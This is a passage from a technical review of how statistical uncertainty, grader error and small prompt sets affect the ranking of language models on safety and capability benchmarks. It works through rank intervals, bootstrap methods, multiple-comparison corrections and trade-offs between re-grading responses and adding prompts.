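| Measured rate | 2.2% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% |

The order is unchanged, so tau, AP correlation and rank-biased overlap with the true ranking are all 1. But if the organization accepts at most 10% unsafe responses, model E now passes with a measured rate of 8.4%, although its true rate is 15%.

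The argument is a convincing reason not to rely on a high rank correlation. A low correlation is still a useful warning, because it means the grader's errors differ between models or its noise is large. Gautam and colleagues compared graders on individual transcripts, not on rankings, so they did not show that any of their graders preserved the order of the models while missing severe failures.

A grader that rates every transcript as critical has a critical-miss rate of zero, so the measure needs a false-alarm rate beside it. A single overall miss rate can also hide differences between models. Missing 5% of model C's unsafe responses but 10% of model D's would be enough to reverse their order.

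### Rare failures, small prompt sets and pass marks

Severe failures are often rare, so comparing models on them requires many prompts. Suppose one model fails severely on 0.5% of requests and another on 1%. On 150 prompts, the expected counts are 0.75 and 1.5. If the models fail independently, the evaluation ranks them correctly 55% of the time, ties them 26% of the time, and reverses them 19% of the time. With 1,500 prompts, it ranks them correctly about 93% of the time.

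Missed failures make models harder to rank, even when the grader misses the same share from every model. For rare failures, the variance of a measured rate is roughly the rate divided by the number of prompts. If a grader misses 44% of failures, the measured gap between two models falls to 56% of its true size, but the standard deviation falls only to about 75% (√0.56) of what it would be with no misses. The evaluation then needs about 1.8 times as many prompts to order the models equally well.

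False alarms can matter even more because there are so many safe responses. If a grader wrongly flags 2.5% of the first model's safe responses and 2% of the second's, both have a measured failure rate of about 3%. The half-point difference in false alarms hides a twofold difference in severe failures, and repeating the evaluation with the same grader would not reveal it.

Each verdict also has a large effect on the score when the scenario set is small. On the eight scenarios of the main SimpleAudit experiment, changing one severity rating by one step moves a model's score by 3.1 points, and changing it from best to worst moves the score by 12.5. With 36 scenarios, the same changes move the score by 0.7 and 2.8 points.

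Two models with nearly the same unsafe-response rate can receive opposite decisions when an evaluation uses a pass mark. Models C and D have true unsafe-response rates of 9.0% and 9.4%, so both should pass if the limit is 10%. On 150 newly drawn prompts, however, C would exceed the limit about 28% of the time and D about 34%. If their results are independent, one passes and the other fails in about 43% of evaluations, and the model that fails is often C, even though its true rate is lower.

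How consistent a pass/fail result looks depends largely on the pass mark. Across the 48 combinations of settings that Li and colleagues tried, Mistral's TruthfulQA score ranged from 37.3% to 69.5%. With a pass mark of 50%, the model passed in exactly half of the combinations, so two combinations chosen at random disagreed 51% of the time, the maximum possible with 48. With a pass mark of 70%, it failed in all of them, so the result was perfectly consistent even though the scores varied just as much.

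Safety rankings can also depend on how evaluators reduce several labels to safe or unsafe, even when the responses and verdicts stay the same. Of the four models that Larsen tested, Gemma 3 refused least often, in 78.5% of its responses, so it ranks last if partial help counts as unsafe. It gave partial help in another 14.4% and complied fully in the remaining 7.1%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 together complied fully in 8.3% of their responses, so Gemma ranks above at least one of them if partial help counts as safe.

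## Ways to report uncertainty instead of a single order

An evaluator can use the scores to estimate a rank interval for each model, meaning the range of places it could plausibly hold, instead of comparing the orders from two runs. If two models have the same interval, the evaluation does not show which is better. A model's position is firm if its interval covers only one place.

### Rank intervals from paired tests

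Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build rank intervals by testing every pair of models. The test uses the difference between the two models' results on each prompt. If n prompts give differences with mean d and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = d / (s / √n).

Models tend to fail on the same prompts, so a paired test can usually detect a smaller gap between two models than a comparison of their separate averages can.

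Each pair needs two one-sided tests, because either model could be the better one. The interval comes from counting the significant results:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better,

worst possible rank = total number of models − number of models shown to be worse.

Suppose a run of the six-model example returns exactly the true rates. The difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points across reruns. Every pair except A/B and C/D differs by at least 4.8 points, or nearly seven standard deviations, so the tests detect all 13 of those differences.

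| Model | Shown to be safer | Shown to be less safe | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | C, D, E, F | [1, 2] |
| B | none | C, D, E, F | [1, 2] |
| C | A, B | E, F | [3, 4] |
| D | A, B | E, F | [3, 4] |
| E | A, B, C, D | F | [5, 5] |
| F | A, B, C, D, E | none | [6, 6] |

If a second run swapped A and B, both would still be inside their intervals, but swapping E and F would put both outside theirs.

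### Correcting for many comparisons

One false test result is enough to make a model's rank interval miss its true rank. If a model faces five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is 23%.

Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction to prevent this. In a companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), they split the 5% error of a 95% interval equally between its two ends. For each end, they sort the p-values of the model's m tests from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 2.5%/m, the next with 2.5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the tests before that one count as significant.

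The Norwegian case study by Gautam and colleagues reports the averages and standard deviations of eight models over ten runs. Unpaired t-tests on these figures give the following intervals.

| Model | Average score | Interval without correction | Interval with Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borealis 27B | 43.7 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| Borealis 12B | 42.3 | [1, 2] | [1, 3] |
| Gemma 27B | 37.6 | [3, 4] | [1, 4] |
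| Gemma 12B | 35.3 | [3, 4] | [3, 4] |
| Borealis 4B | 27.9 | [5, 5] | [5, 5] |
| Gemma 4B | 13.7 | [6, 6] | [6, 6] |
| Borealis 1B | 4.6 | [7, 8] | [7, 8] |
| Gemma 1B | 3.8 | [7, 8] | [7, 8] |

In the tests of whether another model beats Gemma 27B, the smallest p-value is about 0.6%. With seven tests, it would have to be below 0.36% to pass the first threshold, so the procedure stops there and Gemma 27B could still be first. The intervals describe reruns with the same 36 scenarios, auditor and grader.

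The corrected intervals also look slightly inconsistent, because Gemma 27B's includes first place while Borealis 27B's excludes third. This can happen because the 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately, which is called marginal coverage. With eight intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true rank could be as high as 40%. Simultaneous coverage, a 95% guarantee for all the intervals together, requires a correction across all 56 tests. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that marginal coverage doesn't support selection after ranking, so a buyer who picks the top model and then looks up its interval needs simultaneous coverage.

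### What counts as one observation

The test statistic depends on the sample size n, and an evaluator who counts the wrong units as n will get intervals that are far too narrow. Neuhof and Benjamini show this with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Their data covers 15 models, 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions.

Treating every answer as a separate observation gave each model an interval that covered a single rank, as did averaging over questions and treating the 100 wordings as the observations. With the 57 subjects as observations, the intervals overlapped, and three models could all be fourth. The average scores were identical in all three analyses. The intervals were wider with subjects because the models' relative strengths varied much more between subjects than between wordings. The smaller number of observations was not the cause, since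 57 randomly chosen wordings still gave narrow intervals.

The right unit for an interval depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. Intervals that use wordings as the unit show how stable the ranking would be under new instructions for the same questions. Generalising to new subjects requires using subjects as the unit.

It is easy to mistake repeated runs on the same problems for independent results, which gives a confidence interval of the wrong width. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. Treating the 495 results per model as independent gives GPT-4.1 a 95% interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for performance on new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points for performance on these 99 problems.

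The same choice changes the intervals in the six-model example. With the same measured rates, the intervals become much wider if the evaluator wants to generalise from the 150 prompts to the population they came from, assuming the binomial model holds and the models fail independently.

| Model | Reruns on the same prompts | New samples of 150 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 2] | [1, 4] |
| B | [1, 2] | [1, 4] |
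| C | [3, 4] | [1, 5] |
| D | [3, 4] | [1, 5] |
| E | [5, 5] | [3, 5] |
| F | [6, 6] | [6, 6] |

Only F still has a clear rank, and any of the first four models could be the safest. Pairing the results by prompt would narrow the intervals if the models tended to fail on the same prompts.

Rising reduces this uncertainty to one number by counting the complete orders that the data don't rule out and dividing by the number of possible orders. For reruns on the same prompts, four of the 720 orders remain, because only A/B and C/D can swap. For new samples of prompts, 40 remain. Counting the remaining orders exactly is generally intractable for long lists, but good approximations exist. Counting is easier when the list splits into separate groups, as it does for the reruns, where the groups are A/B, C/D, E and F and the count is 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4.

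With enough data, an evaluation can also separate models whose difference is too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a chosen margin instead of zero. With a margin of one percentage point, A and B would keep the rank interval [1, 2] no matter how many times the evaluator reran the test. The evaluator should choose the margin in advance or with separate data.

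### Ranks on a new task

An average over many tasks can hide a model that is first on some and last on others. In their companion paper, Neuhof and Benjamini therefore compute a rank interval for every task and then combine them to predict each model's rank on a task that nobody has tested yet. For one model with N task intervals, the procedure is:

1. Sort the lower ends of the intervals from smallest to largest, and do the same for the upper ends.
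2. Choose an error rate a for this step.
3. Take the lower end at position (N + 1) × a/2, rounded down, and the upper end at position (N + 1) × (1 − a/2), rounded up.

With 19 tasks and an error rate a of 20%, the interval runs from the second-smallest lower end to the second-largest upper end of the task intervals. Its guaranteed coverage is 100% minus a and minus the error rate of the task intervals, which gives 75% if the task intervals have an error rate of 5%.

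This is a prediction interval. It describes how much a model's rank varies from task to task, so it doesn't shrink to a point as the number of tasks grows. The guarantee assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which is doubtful if a safety team adds a new type of harm because existing tests missed it.

The method also needs many tasks, because a must be at least 2/(N + 1). A 95% guarantee requires at least 40 tasks, and an evaluation with five categories of harm could guarantee at most about 67%. Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets, with error rates of 5% and 50%, which guarantee only 45% coverage.

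### The chance of finishing first or in the top three

A rank interval doesn't show how likely a model is to rank first. Zhou and colleagues estimated this probability with a bootstrap, which simulates new data by resampling the old. In each of 2,000 repetitions, they drew 99 problems at random with replacement, using the same draw for every model, then drew five runs with replacement for each problem and ranked the models. The results for the first five models follow.

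| Model | Pass rate | 95% rank interval | Share of resamples in first place | Share in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | [1, 3] | 57% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | [1, 3] | 35% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | [1, 4] | 11% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | [2, 4] | 1% | 21% |
| QwQ-Plus | 72.9% | [5, 7] | 0% | 0% |

The first-place shares add up to more than 100% because tied models each get the better rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini quite clearly belong in the top three, but the data can't show which model is best.

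Only three of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the full ranking were separable at the 95% level. Zhou and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a correction could only have reduced that number. Still, the evaluation distinguishes models better than this count suggests, because the three separable pairs split the ranking into places 1 to 4, 5 to 13, 14, and 15 to 16, and most rank intervals cover only two to four places. An automatic judge ran the submitted programs, so nearly all of the run-to-run variation came from the models' own sampling. The study therefore doesn't measure grader noise, although the same bootstrap would work with an LLM grader's verdicts.

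For two models, a formula can replace the resampling. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, calculate the probability that the higher-scoring model is really better from

z = |difference between the estimates| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two estimates. The probability is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For A and B with a noise of 0.5 points each, z is 0.28 and the probability is 61%. For C and D it is 71%.

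Hariri and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule: declare no winner if the two models' intervals overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference between the scores. If each score has a standard error of 0.5 points, the 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 1.96 points, but a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a gap of only 1.39. Ayyagari objects that comparing separate intervals also ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts, and so finds too many ties.

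Their Bayesian estimates combine the results with a prior assumption about each question, which by default is that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After a single run on 150 questions, this gives every model's estimate a standard deviation of 1.9 points, regardless of the results. The prior determines the uncertainty until there are several runs. The method also covers only the uncertainty from repeated trials on a fixed set of questions.

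An evaluator who must publish an order can rank models by the cautious end of their intervals instead of by their averages. For unsafe-response rates that is the upper end, so a model with a 4.0% rate and little noise could rank ahead of one with a 3.8% rate and a lot of noise. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 ranking methods on 20 models, using 80 runs of four mathematics contests. On three of the contests, the method whose single-run rankings best matched its own 80-run ranking was one that ranked models by a lower bound on their ability.

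Their pooled results also show that a method can produce stable rankings that differ from the usual ranking by accuracy. Nanson's method, a voting rule, had the highest average tau between its single-run rankings and its own full ranking, at 0.89. But its single-run rankings had an average tau of only 0.81 with the ranking by accuracy over all 80 runs, compared with 0.865 for rankings by single-run accuracy.

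### Agreement measures that use the uncertainty

Some measures still compare two rankings but account for uncertainty in the scores. *On Rank Correlation and the Distance Between Rankings* (Carterette, 2009) proposes a distance that corrects for correlations between search systems' scores across topics and comes with a significance test. These correlations almost guarantee a positive and significant tau between two evaluation measures, even if the measures are unrelated. The same problem could arise with AI models, particularly when several are versions of one another and fail on the same prompts.

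*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, proposes three measures of benchmark quality. The first, separability, is the share of all model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Ayyagari's adjacent-position separability covers only models next to each other in the ranking. In the six-model example, the Arena-Hard measure is 13 out of 15 for reruns on the same prompts and 7 out of 15 for new samples of prompts. Like tau, it rises when someone adds models that are easy to tell apart. It also doesn't measure correctness, since a grader with a strong bias towards one writing style could separate the models very well.

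The other two measures compare the benchmark with a reference ranking. Agreement with confidence interval measures how often the two order pairs of models the same way, taking into account whether the scores separate each pair. The pair-rank Brier score is based on probabilities. For each pair of models, the bootstrap gives a probability that the first ranks above the second. The score is the average of

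(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the reference ranking puts the first model ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes cost the most. In the six-model example, the probabilities are 0.61 for A above B, 0.71 for C above D and practically 1 for the other pairs.

| Reference ranking | Tau with the measured order | Pair-rank Brier score |
|---|---|---|
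| A B C D E F | 1 | 0.016 |
| B A C D E F | 0.867 | 0.030 |
| A B C D F E | 0.867 | 0.082 |

The score penalises the E/F disagreement far more than the A/B disagreement, which tau can't do. But it needs a reference. For Arena-Hard, the reference was a ranking based on human votes, whereas an evaluator with two runs could only use one run's probabilities to predict the other run's order.

Evaluators could also compare an observed tau with the value expected from noise alone. This comparison is based on the earlier formula for expected tau and is not an established measure. It is most useful after a change of grader. If two graders have the same underlying order and differ only through noise, the expected tau between them is about √(T₁ × T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are each grader's average tau between its own reruns. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Arena-Hard, this is √(0.96 × 0.92) =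 0.94, but Ayyagari observed only 0.42. Noise can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the graders' underlying orders must differ.

The comparison works less well for RBO when the near-tie is at the top. In the six-model example, reversing only E and F gives a higher RBO than noise alone, so an evaluator who looked for values below the expected RBO would miss the reversal, even though it is the more serious change.

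### When to re-grade and when to add prompts

Intervals show how uncertain a ranking is, but an evaluator with a limited budget also needs to know how to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose there are N prompts with one response each, and the grader reads every response R times. The variance of a model's score is then

σ²(prompt)/N + σ²(grader)/(N × R).

The uncertainty in a model's score has two parts. The first is the variance between prompts, which includes chance variation in the responses. The second is grader noise, and for win-or-loss verdicts its variance, σ²(grader), is half the flip rate. Re-grading the same responses shrinks only the second part, while adding prompts shrinks both.

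For a model that wins half its Arena-Hard comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, a flip rate of 4.94% gives a σ²(grader) of about 0.025 and a σ²(prompt) of about 0.225.

| Prompts | Gradings per response | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.24 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2.15 points |
| 500 | unlimited | 2.12 points |
| 555 | 1 | 2.12 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.58 points |

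Adding 55 prompts to the original 500 reduces uncertainty as much as re-grading the original responses an unlimited number of times. Pooling the re-gradings as if they were independent would hide this and, with ten gradings per response, make the intervals about three times too narrow.

Zhou and colleagues call the largest factor by which repetition can reduce variance the variance ceiling. In this notation it equals 1 + σ²(grader)/σ²(prompt), which is 1.11 for the Gemini example, so re-grading could narrow an interval by at most 5%. Their own experiment repeated the writing of a program instead. The median ceiling there was 1.34, and unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 14%. Repetition helped so little because, averaged over the models, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. They ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, and the ceiling would probably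 be higher at a higher temperature.

Re-grading helps more when the evaluator cares only about these particular prompts, for instance to check whether an update changed a model's score on a fixed test. The first term then drops out, and five gradings reduce the standard deviation in the Gemini example from 0.70 to 0.31 points.

Re-grading also helps when two models are very similar. Suppose two versions of a model deserve different verdicts on only 5% of prompts, with each version better on half of those. The difference in their results then has a variance of 0.05 between prompts and about 0.05 from grader noise. Re-grading could halve the total variance, which with 500 prompts would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 1.4 points towards 1.0.

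Cost matters too. If a new prompt with its response costs c(prompt) and one grading costs c(grading), a formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the best number of gradings per response:

R = √(σ²(grader) × c(prompt) / (σ²(prompt) × c(grading))).

In the Gemini example, five gradings are the best choice only if a new prompt and its response cost about 230 times as much as a grading. That is possible for scenarios that need a medical or legal expert, but unlikely for ordinary chat prompts.

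Some repetition is necessary to measure the noise, even when it barely improves precision. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs in a pilot and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Their estimates from such small pilots were rough. With two runs, the estimated ceiling was off by about 0.25 on average, while the ceiling itself typically exceeded 1 by only 0.34.

Neither term includes the choice of grader, which was by far the largest source of variance in the estimates by Zhu and colleagues.

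### What to publish with a ranking

Ayyagari proposes running the grader at least five times for any published leaderboard entry and publishing the scores from every run, so that readers can compute their own intervals. Neighbouring models should count as tied if a paired bootstrap can't separate them. A paper that claims a new model beats an old one should report the probability that it does. At least two graders from different model families should score the responses, and evaluators should switch off caching where possible.

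The recommendation of five runs does not fit well with Ayyagari's own finding that prompt sampling causes most of the uncertainty between neighbours. Repeated runs make more sense for measuring grader noise than for reducing it. Even for measurement, five runs give little information about a single item, since a response that loses all five times could still have a true win probability of over 40%. Re-grading a random subset of items would often be enough to estimate the average flip rate and would leave money for more prompts.

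Ayyagari also gives a rule of thumb that differences below 3 points on Arena-Hard, or below 0.2 points on MT-Bench, don't support a claim that one model is better. These thresholds depend on the number of prompts and the models tested, so they don't apply to other benchmarks.

Tamba's more limited proposal is to monitor grader disagreement as a health metric alongside the safety scores. A sudden rise would be a good reason to check for a changed grader, different settings or more borderline responses. A steady, low value is less informative, because a consistent grader can still be wrong. To tell which models might change places, readers would also need the gaps between their scores.

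Gautam and colleagues move furthest from rankings. They want evaluators to publish scores together with differences between matched models, critical failure rates and uncertainty, and to name the auditor and grader. They would also require evaluators to report the scenario set, the scoring rules, the number of turns and runs, and a list of claims that the results don't support, such as legal compliance or safety in general.

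Their case study shows what a ranking would leave out. Borealis 27B came first, but it passed 21.7% of its conversations, and its lead over Borealis 12B was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of either model. Its rate of critical failures was lower than Gemma 27B's overall (15.3% against 22.8%), but not on the scenarios about language. An agency that mainly needs good Norwegian might reasonably weigh these results differently from one that gives health advice.

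The proposal by Gautam and colleagues is the most useful of the three for a safety decision, because it includes how severe the failures are and how large the differences are. It has no rule for deciding when two models are tied, but Ayyagari's paired bootstrap could supply one.

### Wide intervals, near-ties and biased graders

Rank intervals may not identify a single best model. If four models could all be first, the intervals give little help to someone who must deploy one. Adding more models to the comparison can widen the intervals, because the correction becomes stricter. A report can publish the order by score alongside the intervals, so readers can still choose the model at the top. The intervals show them when price, speed or another test could reasonably settle the choice. The report should also include the score gaps, since a shared interval could mean that the models are nearly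 equal or that the test was too small to tell them apart.

Bootstrapped rank intervals are less reliable when models are tied or nearly tied. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98.4% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66.1% of the time when some were. Intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction stayed above 98% in both cases. Part of the drop comes from a strict definition of success. If three models are truly tied for first, each one's interval must include all three places. The bootstrap also resamples from the observed data, so a model that scored high by chance in the original data tends to score high in the resamples too and rarely falls to the bottom of the tied group.

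Zhou and colleagues compute their rank intervals with a bootstrap, so the intervals may be too narrow where models are nearly equal. More data wouldn't fix this for exact ties, because their observed order is random at any sample size.

The most serious limitation is that an interval can be narrow and wrong. In the earlier example, the grader misses half of model D's unsafe responses, which lowers D's measured rate from 9.4% to 4.7%. Reruns on the same prompts then give D the interval [1, 3] and C the interval [4, 4]. Both intervals exclude the true ranks, which are fourth for D and third for C. More runs and more prompts would make the evaluator more confident in these wrong ranks.

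Correcting this takes information from outside the grader. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) combines many comparisons by an LLM grader with a small number by people to give each model a rank-set, the set of places it could hold. With enough data, the rank-sets have a user-chosen probability of covering the ranking that human preferences imply. In tests on data from the public site Chatbot Arena, rank-sets built from LLM comparisons alone often contradicted human preferences. Neuhof and Benjamini's rank intervals also work with pairwise preferences, but they don't include a human correction.

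The same idea applies to unsafe-response rates. The corrected rate is the grader's average over all the responses it scored, plus the average human verdict minus the average grader verdict on a separate sample that both judged. If the grader scores 1,500 of D's responses and people check another 150, the estimate is centred on the correct 9.4%, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 points from the 150 human verdicts alone.

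The grader's verdicts therefore still add information, but the small human sample accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. C and D would stay tied, and so might several other pairs. The correction also depends on the human verdicts being right and on the checked responses being a random sample. If people checked only responses that the grader had flagged as unsafe, they would never see the unsafe responses it missed.
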